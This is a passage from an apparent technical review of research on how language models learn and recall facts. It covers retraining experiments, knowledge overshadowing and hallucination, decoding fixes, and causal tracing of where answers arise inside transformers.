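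To test for such leftovers, Oji and colleagues used facts that the model got wrong in English and so probably hadn't transferred. The model trained after co-occurrence removal answered 30.1% of these correctly in Persian, compared with 24.4% after subject removal and 24.1% for the English model. They conclude that removing co-occurrences within sentences does not remove a fact. The result supports this, but it is based on only 71 correct answers after co-occurrence removal and 59 after subject removal, with one model trained on each version of the text.

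#### The effect of an unfamiliar name

Subject removal also makes the subject's Persian name unfamiliar to the model. The neutral sentences were meant to test whether this unfamiliarity matters, and the result depends on the question format. When the models had to complete statements, the one trained on neutral sentences did worse than the one trained without the names. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repetitive neutral sentences may have weakened what the model had learned in English.

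With prompts in a question-and-answer format, the order reverses. Averaged over five wordings, the model trained on neutral sentences scored 31.1% with close options, compared with 28.2% after subject removal and 32.0% after co-occurrence removal. With random options, the scores were 43.7%, 38.0% and 42.7%. Training with the names only in neutral sentences thus worked about as well as removing only the sentences that pair subject and object. Much of the additional drop in accuracy from subject removal may therefore come from unfamiliar names rather than missing facts. The same concern applies to the OLMo result, where learning was completely suppressed, because the researchers had no version with the names put back.

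Removing text can't show an effect on relations the models never learned, such as place of death. On that relation, all the models scored near or below the English model, even after training on the full Persian text. For "capital of", by contrast, accuracy with close options fell from 96% to 48% after subject removal.

### How wrong options can hide a cue

Randomly chosen wrong options often leave only one plausible answer. Suppose a question asks where an Iranian poet was born and offers Shiraz, Chicago, Vienna, Osaka and Lima. A model that associates the poet's name with Iran will choose Shiraz even if it hasn't learned where the poet was born. If the other options are Isfahan, Tabriz, Mashhad and Kerman, that association no longer helps.

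Oji and colleagues followed this principle in choosing their close options. For capitals, they used other large cities in the country, the capitals of neighbouring countries and cities with similar names. For birthplaces, they used cities in the region that the person's name suggests. They generated the options with Claude Opus 4.6 and checked that each one was wrong.

The choice of options reversed one of the study's main comparisons. Oji and colleagues calculate a transfer score, which is the share of facts a model answers correctly in Persian among those it answers correctly in English. These are the scores after subject removal:

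| Wrong options | Persian-related facts | General facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.2% | 48.7% |
| Close | 25.0% | 41.5% |

With random options, the model seems to transfer Persian-related facts more easily than general ones. With close options it does much worse on them, scoring only five points above chance. Oji and colleagues attribute the reversal to the names, since a Persian name points to an Iranian answer and random options rarely include a second Iranian one. The low score with close options fits the model having had little English knowledge of these subjects to transfer. The median Persian-related subject appears 284 times in the English training text, compared with about 196,000 times for the median general subject.

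The two rows of the table also cover different facts, because random options make the English questions easier too and more facts enter the calculation. The published percentages imply that the 55.2% is 32 of 58 Persian-related facts and the 25.0% is 6 of 24. Many of the additional facts probably entered because the model used the same cue in English. A cue that works in both languages then looks like knowledge carried from one to the other. The 25.0% is imprecise because it is based on only 24 facts, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the rows.

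The English model shows a similar pattern when the options are random, with transfer scores of 44.2% for Persian-related facts and 31.8% for general ones. This is odd, because a model without Persian training should have trouble recognising a Persian name in Persian script. The spelling of the options may have helped, since foreign names written in Persian letters tend to look different from Persian ones, and a model might match a subject to an option that looks similar.

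Close options are also an imperfect test of factual knowledge, because a model that has learned that an author lived in Iran, but not in which city, will still do badly on them. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects both cues and partial knowledge. In their causal analysis, Oji and colleagues assume that cues contribute negligibly when the options are close. If cues still help a little, the estimate of transfer from English is too high.

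That estimate also depends on the baseline. Oji and colleagues could not train a model without the relevant English facts, so they assumed it would score 20%, the rate for guessing. The model trained after subject removal scored 32.4%, which gives an effect of 12.4 points. The effect falls to 6.4 points if the baseline is instead the 26.0% that the English model scored in Persian.

### Replacing names instead of deleting documents

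Another way to keep the amount of text constant is to replace only the names in each sentence. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with labels such as PERSON184. They trained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on this text and compared each with a model of the same design trained on the original.

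The models trained without names scored close to random when they had to answer from memory. When the question came with a passage containing the answer, they did better than the ordinary models. For example, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% on LAMA questions with supporting text, against 43.2% for its ordinary counterpart. The models trained without names therefore still had the general ability to understand and answer questions.

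The loss of recall is hard to interpret because Cohen and colleagues also replaced names in the test questions, and a model can't recall where someone identified only as PERSON184 was born. They report that their main trends held when they varied this step, but a model still can't link a fact to a name that hardly ever appeared in its training text. Removing names also removes both statements of facts and bare co-occurrences, so the experiment can't show which of them a model normally relies on.

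### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. One is to use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example carried slightly less weight. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested these estimates by retraining. For each fact, they trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the text that contains it, then checked whether influence functions identified the right examples. On average, the examples with high influence were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact.

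The experiment only works for facts that a model learns from the text in question. Sindlinger and colleagues started with BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts, and a 5.6-billion-token sample of openly licensed text. The subject and object appeared together more than ten times for only 601 of the facts, and the model trained on the sample answered 3.6% of the questions correctly, so they had to train another model on Wikipedia. They also kept only facts for which the full model preferred the correct answer and the model trained without the relevant text did not. This is a sensible way to check influence functions, but it excludes facts that a model can get right without that text.

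Christoph and others (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that models recalled some facts whose subject and object never appeared together in the documents the researchers had matched. Christoph and others attribute this to the models' bias toward certain answers and to transfer from related facts. The remaining accuracy in the OLMo and Persian experiments may have similar causes.

### Learning from a document and learning a pairing

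The retraining experiments consistently show that text mentioning both the subject and the object of a fact helps a model learn to answer correctly. Removing such text lowers accuracy, adding it raises accuracy, and removing a similar amount of other text has little effect. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation or an adjusted estimate.

If a model loses a fact after retraining without the documents that mention both names, the result doesn't show whether it had learned the fact or only that the names go together. Suppose a researcher removes every document that mentions both Lindgren and Sweden, and the retrained model no longer answers "Sweden" when asked where she was born. Some of those documents gave her birthplace, and others mentioned her Swedish publisher or a Swedish prize. The model would lose the answer whether it had learned her birthplace from the first group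 or had only associated the two names through all the documents.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to remove the documents that state the fact in one run, and the documents that contain only the other co-occurrences in another. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to distinguish the two kinds in a sample, but judged this impractical for the millions of documents in a stretch of training. Classifying only the documents that already match by name would take less work, but a judge that agrees moderately with people would misclassify many of them.

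Varying the questions in retraining experiments would also help. If adding documents about Lindgren and Sweden made a model more likely to answer "Sweden" when asked where she was born, but not when asked which country she had never visited, that would suggest it had learned more than a pairing. Elazar and colleagues' anti-patterns could supply such questions. The OLMo and Persian experiments measured only whether the model chose the correct object for the original relation. With synthetic training sets, researchers don't have to sort real documents, because they decide how often two names appear together and whether any sentence states a fact about them.

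## How training stores a co-occurrence instead of a fact

Training a language model to predict the next word adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss. At each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. It doesn't depend on how the model arrived at that probability. If the text reads "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", a model that has learned the fact can have the same loss as one that has only learned to produce "Copperton" after "Andoria".

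A made-up example shows why a model tends to learn the pairing first. Ten sentences mention the country of Andoria and then name one of 20 cities. Eight of the sentences name its capital, Copperton, and two name its main port, Northbridge. A model that has learned nothing gives each city a probability of 1/20, so its average loss is ln 20, about 3.0. If it learns how often each city follows "Andoria", it will give Copperton 80% and Northbridge 20% whatever the sentence is about, and the loss falls to about 0.5. Learning to distinguish "capital" from "port" can remove only the remaining 0.5.

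Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, derive a related result for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They look at subsequences, which are words that appear in a text in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. In their derivation, the training signal that links a subsequence s to a next word y has an upper limit proportional to

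P(s) · | p̂(y | s) − P(y | s) |

P(s) is the share of training examples that contain s, p̂(y | s) is the average probability the model gives to y in those examples, and P(y | s) is how often y actually comes next. "Andoria" appears in all ten sentences, but "port" and "Andoria" appear together in only two. A shorter subsequence is always at least as common as a longer one that contains it, so for the same gap between p̂(y | s) and P(y | s), the name alone can receive a stronger signal than the name combined with the relation. Sun and colleagues conclude that frequent subsequences dominate training. However, an upper limit shows only that rare subsequences can't receive a strong signal, and frequent ones may still receive a weak one.

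### Teaching models the same facts in two kinds of text

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested whether the form of the training text affects which kind of link a model learns. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. Copperton, for example, is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 3 and Gemma models on one of two texts:

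- **Narrative text** states each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton".
- **Referencing text** only implies the fact. One passage gives four cities a colour each, with Copperton in green, and ends by stating that the capital city of Andoria is coloured in green. Two other templates are multiple-choice questions answered with a letter.

To see what the models had learned, they calculated two ratios:

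Comparison ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Northbridge" | "The capital city of Andoria is")

Negation ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should have a high comparison ratio and a high negation ratio. After training on the narrative text, the models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, so they gave "Copperton" about the same probability with or without "not". After training on the referencing text, both ratios were well above 1.

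The models also differed in what they could do with the facts. The table gives accuracy when the prompt included five solved examples.

| Model and training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Reverse question | Comparing two animals | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, narrative | 100% | 58.2% | 52.5% | 65.0% | 38.8% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, referencing | 100% | 98.8% | 97.5% | 84.0% | 92.5% |
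| Gemma 7B, narrative | 100% | 53.1% | 49.9% | 55.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 7B, referencing | 95.0% | 98.8% | 92.5% | 68.0% | 81.2% |

A reverse question asks which city is famous for its lion. A comparison question asks whether Copperton's famous animal runs faster than Northbridge's, and guessing would score about 50%. A two-step question asks which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. The same pattern held for the larger LLaMA 3 70B, which scored 35.0% on two-step questions after narrative training and 91.2% after referencing training.

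The two-step scores are striking because *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that Llama 3 8B could not combine two invented facts. The form of the training text may partly explain the difference, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The multiple-choice scores are less informative. Zhang, Li and Wu warn in their appendix that training a model on the multiple-choice template makes its result on that test meaningless, because it will score close to 100%.

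#### What the referencing text changes

Zhang, Li and Wu argue that the referencing text removes the co-occurrence, because each passage mentions several cities and mentions the capital no more often than the others. But they chose the other cities at random for each passage and always included the capital, so over the whole training text, Andoria still appears with its capital, Copperton, more often than with any other city.

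The two texts differ more clearly in what the model has to predict. In the narrative text, it can reduce its loss by producing "Copperton" after certain words. The colour passage ends with "green", and to predict that word the model has to work out which of the four cities belongs with Andoria. Training on the colour passage therefore rewards a link between Andoria and its city that the model can use as a step towards another answer.

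However, a model could find the right colour by storing only that the two names go together. Each country in the dataset has only one city and one relation to it, so the model never has to distinguish a capital from a port. The experiment therefore shows a difference between a link that a model can use in many kinds of question and one that it can use only for completion. It is weaker evidence that the first kind of link includes the relation. Only the negation ratio is relevant to that, and earlier research found that language models handle negation inconsistently. A better test would give each country a capital and a port, then ask about both.

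The narrative models scored between 35% and 39% on two-step questions, where guessing among the 20 possible animals would score about 5%. Zhang, Li and Wu accept that direct statements also teach the more useful kind of link, but only weakly.

#### Where the network stores each kind of link

To locate the two kinds of learning, Zhang, Li and Wu reset the parameters to their values before fine-tuning, one layer after another, and tested the models at each stage. They worked once from the first layer up and once from the last layer down. Resetting a layer is an intervention on the trained network, so a drop in accuracy shows that the model's accuracy depended on what fine-tuning had changed in that layer.

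After narrative training, accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third, the layers closest to the input. After referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. Zhang, Li and Wu conclude that the middle layers hold co-occurrence statistics and the lower layers hold factual associations.

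However, when they fine-tuned only the first ten layers of LLaMA 3 8B on the narrative text, the model still answered every direct question correctly but scored 51.2% on multiple choice. The lower layers can evidently store the less useful kind of link when no other layers are trained. Where a link is stored depends on how the model was trained, so an answer's reliance on a lower layer is not enough to show that the model recalled a fact.

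### Two remedies

The first remedy is to rewrite facts in the referencing style. Zhang, Li and Wu tried this with MQuAKE-T, a set of real facts recently added to Wikipedia. LLaMA 3 8B scored 61.3% on multi-step questions after training on the original statements and 74.6% after training on the rewritten ones. For the 70B model, the scores were 77.9% and 85.7%. Accuracy on single-fact questions was about 98% with either text. The facts were not all new to the models, since the 8B model answered 81.3% of the single-fact questions correctly before fine-tuning. Rewriting ordinary documents would also be much harder than rewriting isolated facts, because it requires identifying the facts in them first.

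The second remedy, active forgetting, works with ordinary statements. Once a model predicts its training text as well as it can, almost no loss remains to reduce, so it stops learning even if it has learned only the pairings. Zhang, Li and Wu therefore trained a model, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their original values, and trained it again on the same text. The reset raised the loss, so the lower layers could keep learning.

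| Test | 8B, ordinary training | 8B, active forgetting | 70B, ordinary training | 70B, active forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, multiple choice | 58.2% | 71.3% | 42.5% | 67.3% |
| Invented facts, two steps | 38.8% | 51.2% | 35.0% | 46.2% |
| MQuAKE-T, multi-step | 61.3% | 66.2% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| Wikipedia articles, multi-step | 30.9% | 33.0% | 37.3% | 38.6% |

The gains are large for the invented facts and small for Wikipedia articles, which are closest to the text that models normally train on. Both remedies still improved answers to new kinds of question. By contrast, Kang and Choi's debiased fine-tuning, which removed facts with frequent pairings, helped only with the facts it kept. All of these experiments added facts to models that had already finished their main training, and Zhang, Li and Wu did not test whether the remedies would work during it.

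### When a frequent association displaces a rarer fact

A model can also read a true statement during training and still give an answer that belongs to a more common statement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025; a different team from Zhang, Li and Wu) call this overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, a paper on hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. In one of their examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

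Their formulation compares two groups of training statements that share some words. The popular group has m statements, all with answer A, and the rarer group has n statements with answer B. Overshadowing occurs when a question contains the words that identify the rarer group but the model gives answer A. The relative popularity of the two groups is

P = m / n

and the relative hallucination rate is

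R = HR / RR

HR, the hallucination rate, is the probability that the model gives answer A to a question from the rarer group. RR, the recall rate, is the probability that it gives answer A to a question from the popular group, where A is correct. Dividing by RR prevents a model from getting a low R just because it never learned the popular answer.

One of the paper's training sets contains six invented events, five located in Dubai and one in Istanbul, so P is 5. Suppose a model trained on many such sets gives the popular answer to 90% of the popular questions and 36% of the rare ones. R is then 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4.

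Zhang and colleagues propose that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of P:

R = α · log(P / P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. In the made-up case, if doubling P to 10 raised R to 0.5, every further doubling would add another 0.1, so R would be 0.6 at a ratio of 20 and 0.7 at a ratio of 40. The line would pass 1 at a ratio of 320, meaning that the model gave the popular answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The law can therefore hold only over a limited range.

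They propose similar formulas for model size and relative length. Relative length is the total number of shared and distinguishing words divided by the number of distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", six words are shared and only "singer" distinguishes the question, so the relative length is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. As the shared part gets longer, the distinguishing word tends to have less effect on the model's answer.

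#### Testing the law on controlled text

Zhang and colleagues tested the formulas on meaningless sentences made of randomly chosen tokens, so neither general knowledge nor the form of a name could affect the answers. They varied the popularity ratio from 2 to 100 while keeping the relative length at 5, then varied the relative length from 1 to 100 while keeping the popularity ratio at 5. R rose roughly in line with the logarithm of each.

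Because the researchers chose the ratios, the experiment was an intervention on the training text and avoids the hidden confounders that affect estimates from natural text. It shows that frequency alone can produce errors even when no training sentence is wrong.

The evidence on model size is weaker. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, but they came from several families with different designs. The main text describes training all of them from scratch, whereas the appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the same data. If some of the larger models had already been trained on ordinary text, the comparison would mix the effects of size and earlier training. The paper also gives the amount of training text as both 19.6 million and 1.96 million tokens.

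Zhang and colleagues used the constants from the random sentences to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The tasks included the times and locations of invented events, negated questions, logical ordering and well-known proverbs with changed endings. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the measured rate. This is good agreement for such different text, although the fine-tuning sets had the same artificial structure of popular and rare groups.

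The evidence from text that nobody had arranged in this way is mostly anecdotal. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the open model OLMo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Zhang and colleagues report five prompts of this kind and show that the dominant group was more frequent in OLMo's training text each time. They also told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely it was to be alive when the box was opened. The model answered 0%. With a longer description of the experiment, it answered 50%, as if the cat had been alive at the start. The longer prompt is an intervention on the input, but a single case can't show how common the error is.

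### Restoring the influence of an overlooked word

Zhang and colleagues also developed CoDA, a method that changes how a trained model chooses its output. It hides one word of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without that word. If hiding a word makes little difference to the favoured answers, the model may be overlooking it. CoDA then scores each plausible answer y by

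log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the overlooked word)

In one of the paper's examples, a model answered "Yoshua Bengio" when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning. Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 30% when the question includes the word "African" and 40% when it doesn't, and gives an African researcher 10% with the word and 2% without it. The ratio is 0.75 for Bengio and 5 for the other researcher, so CoDA picks the other researcher. CoDA excludes answers with less than a hundredth of the top answer's probability, because even a very unlikely answer can have a high ratio.

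The table compares CoDA with ordinary decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, CoDA | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a requested new ending | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Passages with a changed answer | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Times of invented events | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
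| Random-token sentences | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |

The first two tests measure whether a model follows the prompt when it conflicts with something it has memorised, not whether it can recall a rare fact. On ordinary factual questions, CoDA made little difference. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions and from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA, and fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU. Either overshadowing causes few of the errors on those tests, or CoDA can't correct it there, perhaps because the model never learned the rarer fact. But the large gains on the other tests show that the correct answer was often among the model's plausible candidates, even though it wasn't ranked first.

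### How overshadowing changes during training

The law gives a single value of R for a trained model, but R can change during training. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random-token sentences similar to those of Zhang and colleagues, and measured R after every pass through the training text. In many of the settings, R rose to almost 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero.

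Huang and colleagues explain this by how much of the loss comes from the rarer statements. If there are five popular statements for every rare one, and each has the same loss, the rare one accounts for a sixth of the total, so training mostly improves the popular answers. If the loss on each popular statement then falls to a tenth of its original value while the loss on the rare one stays the same, the rare one accounts for two thirds of the total, and further training mostly improves the rare answer. The measured share of the loss from rare statements rose before R began to fall, which fits this explanation.

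Larger models and models trained with a higher popularity ratio started overshadowing sooner but recovered faster. The result for the popularity ratio seems to contradict the law, but the experimental design may explain it. Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, so a ratio of 100 left room for about one-seventeenth as many rare statements as a ratio of 5. Models trained at the higher ratio had fewer exceptions to learn and finished learning them earlier. A larger training set slowed recovery.

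These results make the law harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained for 40 passes, and their standard settings for popularity and length match one of Huang and colleagues' conditions. Their values of R may therefore describe models that had not finished learning the rarer statements. If so, longer training would have produced different constants. Huang and colleagues suggest that real models never finish learning many facts because their training text is so large and varied that the rarer statements get too little training.

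#### Looking for overshadowing inside the network

Huang and colleagues' framework, PhantomCircuit, also examines the model's attention heads, the components that pass information from one word's position to another. It searches for a circuit, a small set of connections that the model needs to tell a rare question from a popular one. The researchers give the model both questions and record how its internal values differ. They then use gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to the rare answer, and remove the connections that contribute little by this estimate.

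In a trained network, attention heads that focused on the distinguishing word tended to appear in the circuit as R fell and disappear as it rose. This correlation doesn't show that the heads caused the recovery, because the additional training could have caused both. The scores for individual connections also only estimate the effect of an intervention, because the method calculates them from gradients instead of changing each connection separately.

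Huang and colleagues intervened directly by removing the low-scoring connections from a 410-million-parameter model, which they had fine-tuned on invented facts, and running what remained. In one published case, the probability of the correct answer's first token rose from 17.7% to 46.3%, making it the most likely token. They show only a few such cases, and they chose the number of connections that most favoured the rare answer over the popular one, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The result shows that the network still contained enough information to produce the rare answer, but not that the removed connections are the usual cause of overshadowing.

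*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar link between attention and errors during fine-tuning. Training on unknown facts reduced attention to the key entities in a question, while training on known facts increased it. The resulting errors spread more readily to questions with similar wording than to questions with related meanings. Adding a few known facts late in training restored attention and reduced the errors, but because both changed at once, this doesn't establish that the loss of attention caused the errors.

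### Tracing a wrong answer to words in the prompt

Sun and colleagues worked backwards from wrong answers to the words that triggered them. They measure the association between a subsequence s in the prompt and an answer o by

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o | s is in the prompt) / P(o) ]

A value above zero means the answer is more likely when those words are present. In one example, OLMo-7B was more likely to identify an unnamed singer as Elton John after reading that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*. Elton John wrote songs for the film, so the words are associated with him, but the sentence is no evidence that he is the singer.

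Their method finds a trigger by making 512 variants of the prompt, replacing random words with similar ones, and then searching for the subsequence most strongly associated with the wrong answer. In a separate test, they kept half of the prompt's tokens and filled the remaining places in four ways, including with random tokens and with text written by another model. They checked how often the model gave the same wrong answer.

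With the subsequences the method selected, the error recurred 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time for OLMo-7B, compared with 19.8% and 27.5% for the best existing methods. Both steps are interventions on the prompt, so they show that the selected words help produce the error in many contexts, but not how the model learned the link.

Sun and colleagues used OLMo's public training text to calculate how often documents containing the trigger also contained the wrong answer. They compared this with how often the trigger reproduced the error and found a correlation of 0.72. This step is observational and has the same weakness as other frequency counts. The study also traced only wrong answers. Correct answers may depend on short subsequences just as strongly, so the results don't show that this dependence distinguishes errors from recalled facts.

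### Does overshadowing get worse as models grow?

Zhang and colleagues found that R rose with model size. They suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and lose the distinctions that rarer facts depend on. Smith and colleagues, who asked models for scholarly references, found that recall improved with size. Their formula for the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

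quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ N + 0.46 · log₁₀ W − 5.19)

N is the number of parameters, which the fitted values imply is in billions, and W is the number of publications on the topic. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a topic with a million publications, the formula gives about 0.25 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with 1,000 publications, it gives 0.08 and 0.51. The formula is based on 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Model size alone accounts for 42.1% of the variation and topic frequency adds 17.8%, for a total R² of 0.599 (unrelated to the hallucination rate R).

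Both findings can be true because they measure different things. The following made-up figures show how a larger model could recall many more rare facts and still have a higher R.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Popular question, popular answer (RR) | 50% | 90% |
| Rare question, popular answer (HR) | 20% | 45% |
| Rare question, correct answer | 10% | 50% |
| Rare question, some other answer | 70% | 5% |
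| R = HR / RR | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The smaller model's answers mostly fit neither group. The larger model has learned both groups better, so when it gets a rare question wrong, it nearly always gives the popular answer. R counts only those errors, while Smith and colleagues' score counts all errors.

Their results conflict with the explanation that larger models lose rare facts through compression. The references that larger models recalled correctly tended to be less well known. The median paper recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, versus 806 for the 405B version. Some of the smallest models also produced errors that look like overshadowing. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

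Huang and colleagues' results could reconcile the two findings. If larger models overshadow sooner and recover faster, a comparison early in training will show more overshadowing in the larger model, and a later one will show less. The models that Smith and colleagues tested had finished training on very large amounts of text. They may have recovered for moderately rare facts but not for the rarest. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the study's largest model of known size, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications.

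Smith and colleagues' study is observational, though, and larger models may also have had better training data. The researchers let each model choose which references to give, so they did not test whether a popular answer displaced a particular rare one. A direct test would train models of different sizes on the same text and, at several points in training, separately record correct, popular and other answers to rare questions. Huang and colleagues come closest, but their largest model has 2.8 billion parameters, and they compare sizes using random tokens instead of facts.

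## Where exact recall and heuristic recall differ inside the model

Retraining can show which text taught a model an answer. To study how the trained model produces that answer, researchers change its internal values while it processes a question.

A transformer represents each token of the prompt by a vector, its hidden state, and passes these states through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a state by adding two terms:

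new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The attention block uses several parallel attention heads to bring in information from other positions in the prompt. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a simple two-layer network, works on each position separately, so what it adds depends only on its parameters and the state it receives. The model computes its prediction for the next word from the final state of the prompt's last token.

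GPT-type models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. When a prompt begins with "Astrid Lindgren", the last token of her name is the first position where the model has the whole name. The model's internal state at that position is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about her birth or her publisher.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find the hidden states that matter most for a factual answer. They ran the model three times on each prompt:

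1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put one clean hidden state back.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability that it brings back:

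IE = P(answer | noise, one state restored) − P(answer | noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements, noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring top-layer states at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there.

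To check the role of the MLP blocks, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state while keeping the MLP outputs at that position corrupted. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring one from a higher layer still worked. The MLP blocks in between had evidently added something the answer needed. They proposed that these blocks recall stored properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

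The experiment shows that restoring the state was enough to recover part of the answer, but it doesn't show whether that state carried the fact itself or only a general association.

### Three steps from subject to answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves between positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to chosen words over several consecutive layers, and described recall in three steps.

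In the first step, subject enrichment, the early MLP blocks add many related words to the state of the subject's last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the state into a ranking of words, took the top 50, and calculated what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose to nearly 50% in the higher layers. Disabling ten early MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL cut the share by about 88%, while disabling attention cut it by less than 30%.

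In the second step, information about the relation reaches the last token. Blocking attention in fairly early layers to the words outside the subject's name lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. In the third step, the answer moves from the subject's state to the last token. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

For 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention block ranked the model's final answer first. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word. When the last token could not attend to the subject, at least one attention block still ranked the final answer first for 30.2% of the prompts. Some information about the subject may have reached the last token through the words between them, or the answer may have come from the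 template alone.

The measure of enrichment counts words that appear in text about a subject, which is a form of co-occurrence. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". An enriched state therefore contains both facts and loose associations, and whether the model recalls a fact depends on how it selects from them.

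Both teams studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, and they treated those completions as recalled facts.

### Sorting correct answers by how they arose

Saynova and colleagues checked this assumption for the 1,209 prompts in Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset that earlier work had counted as known to GPT-2 XL. In 510 of them, they found a surface cue that could explain the answer: 335 had a template that favoured it, 155 had a person's name that suggested it, and 20 had both. They also flagged 365 prompts, including 172 of those 510, whose subjects had so few Wikipedia page views that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. About 478 prompts, or 40%, had a popular subject and no detected cue. Some of those answers could still be guesses, because the dataset has only one wording per fact, so they couldn't check whether the model gives the same answer across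 wordings.

Some of the prompts are unsuitable. One type ends "professionally plays the sport of ice", which makes "hockey" the obvious completion whoever the subject is. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject's name made the model more likely to give the original answer. Eight prompts contain the word "not", so the supposedly correct completion is false.

The count of 510 may be too high because a model does not have to use every available cue. Saynova and colleagues detected name cues by prompting the model for the country where the subject's name is common and looking for the answer among its top ten predictions. Given a famous person's full name, the model might predict the right country from facts it has learned about the person rather than from the name itself.

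To study the different kinds of answer separately, they built the PRISM datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They used seven relations, including place of birth and "capital of", and applied three criteria:

- **Fact completion:** the model's output has the right type, such as a place when the prompt asks for a birthplace.
- **Confidence:** the answer is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. An answer that appears for only one wording counts as guesswork.
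- **No reliance on heuristics:** the answer does not overlap with the subject's name, the name does not suggest it, and the model does not favour it when "He", "She" or "It" replaces the subject. The subject must also be popular enough for the model to have probably memorised the fact.

For comparison, they added ordinary Wikipedia sentences in which the next word is not a fact. The table shows how they filled each category and how many prompts it had for GPT-2 XL.

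| Category | Subjects | Selected answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real and popular | Confident, correct, no detected cue | 1,322, about 191 facts |
| Heuristic recall | Invented | Confident, one detected type of cue | 8,352 |
| Guesswork | Real and little known | Right type, but given for only one wording | 3,282 |
| Ordinary text | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | Next word is not a fact | 1,000 |

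GPT-2 XL confidently predicted that Serok Nuvrome, an invented person, was a citizen of Ukraine, a country it also associated with his name. It predicted that Balo Windhair, also invented, was a citizen of Canada, which it favoured for that prompt template whatever the subject.

### Tracing and knockout results for each category

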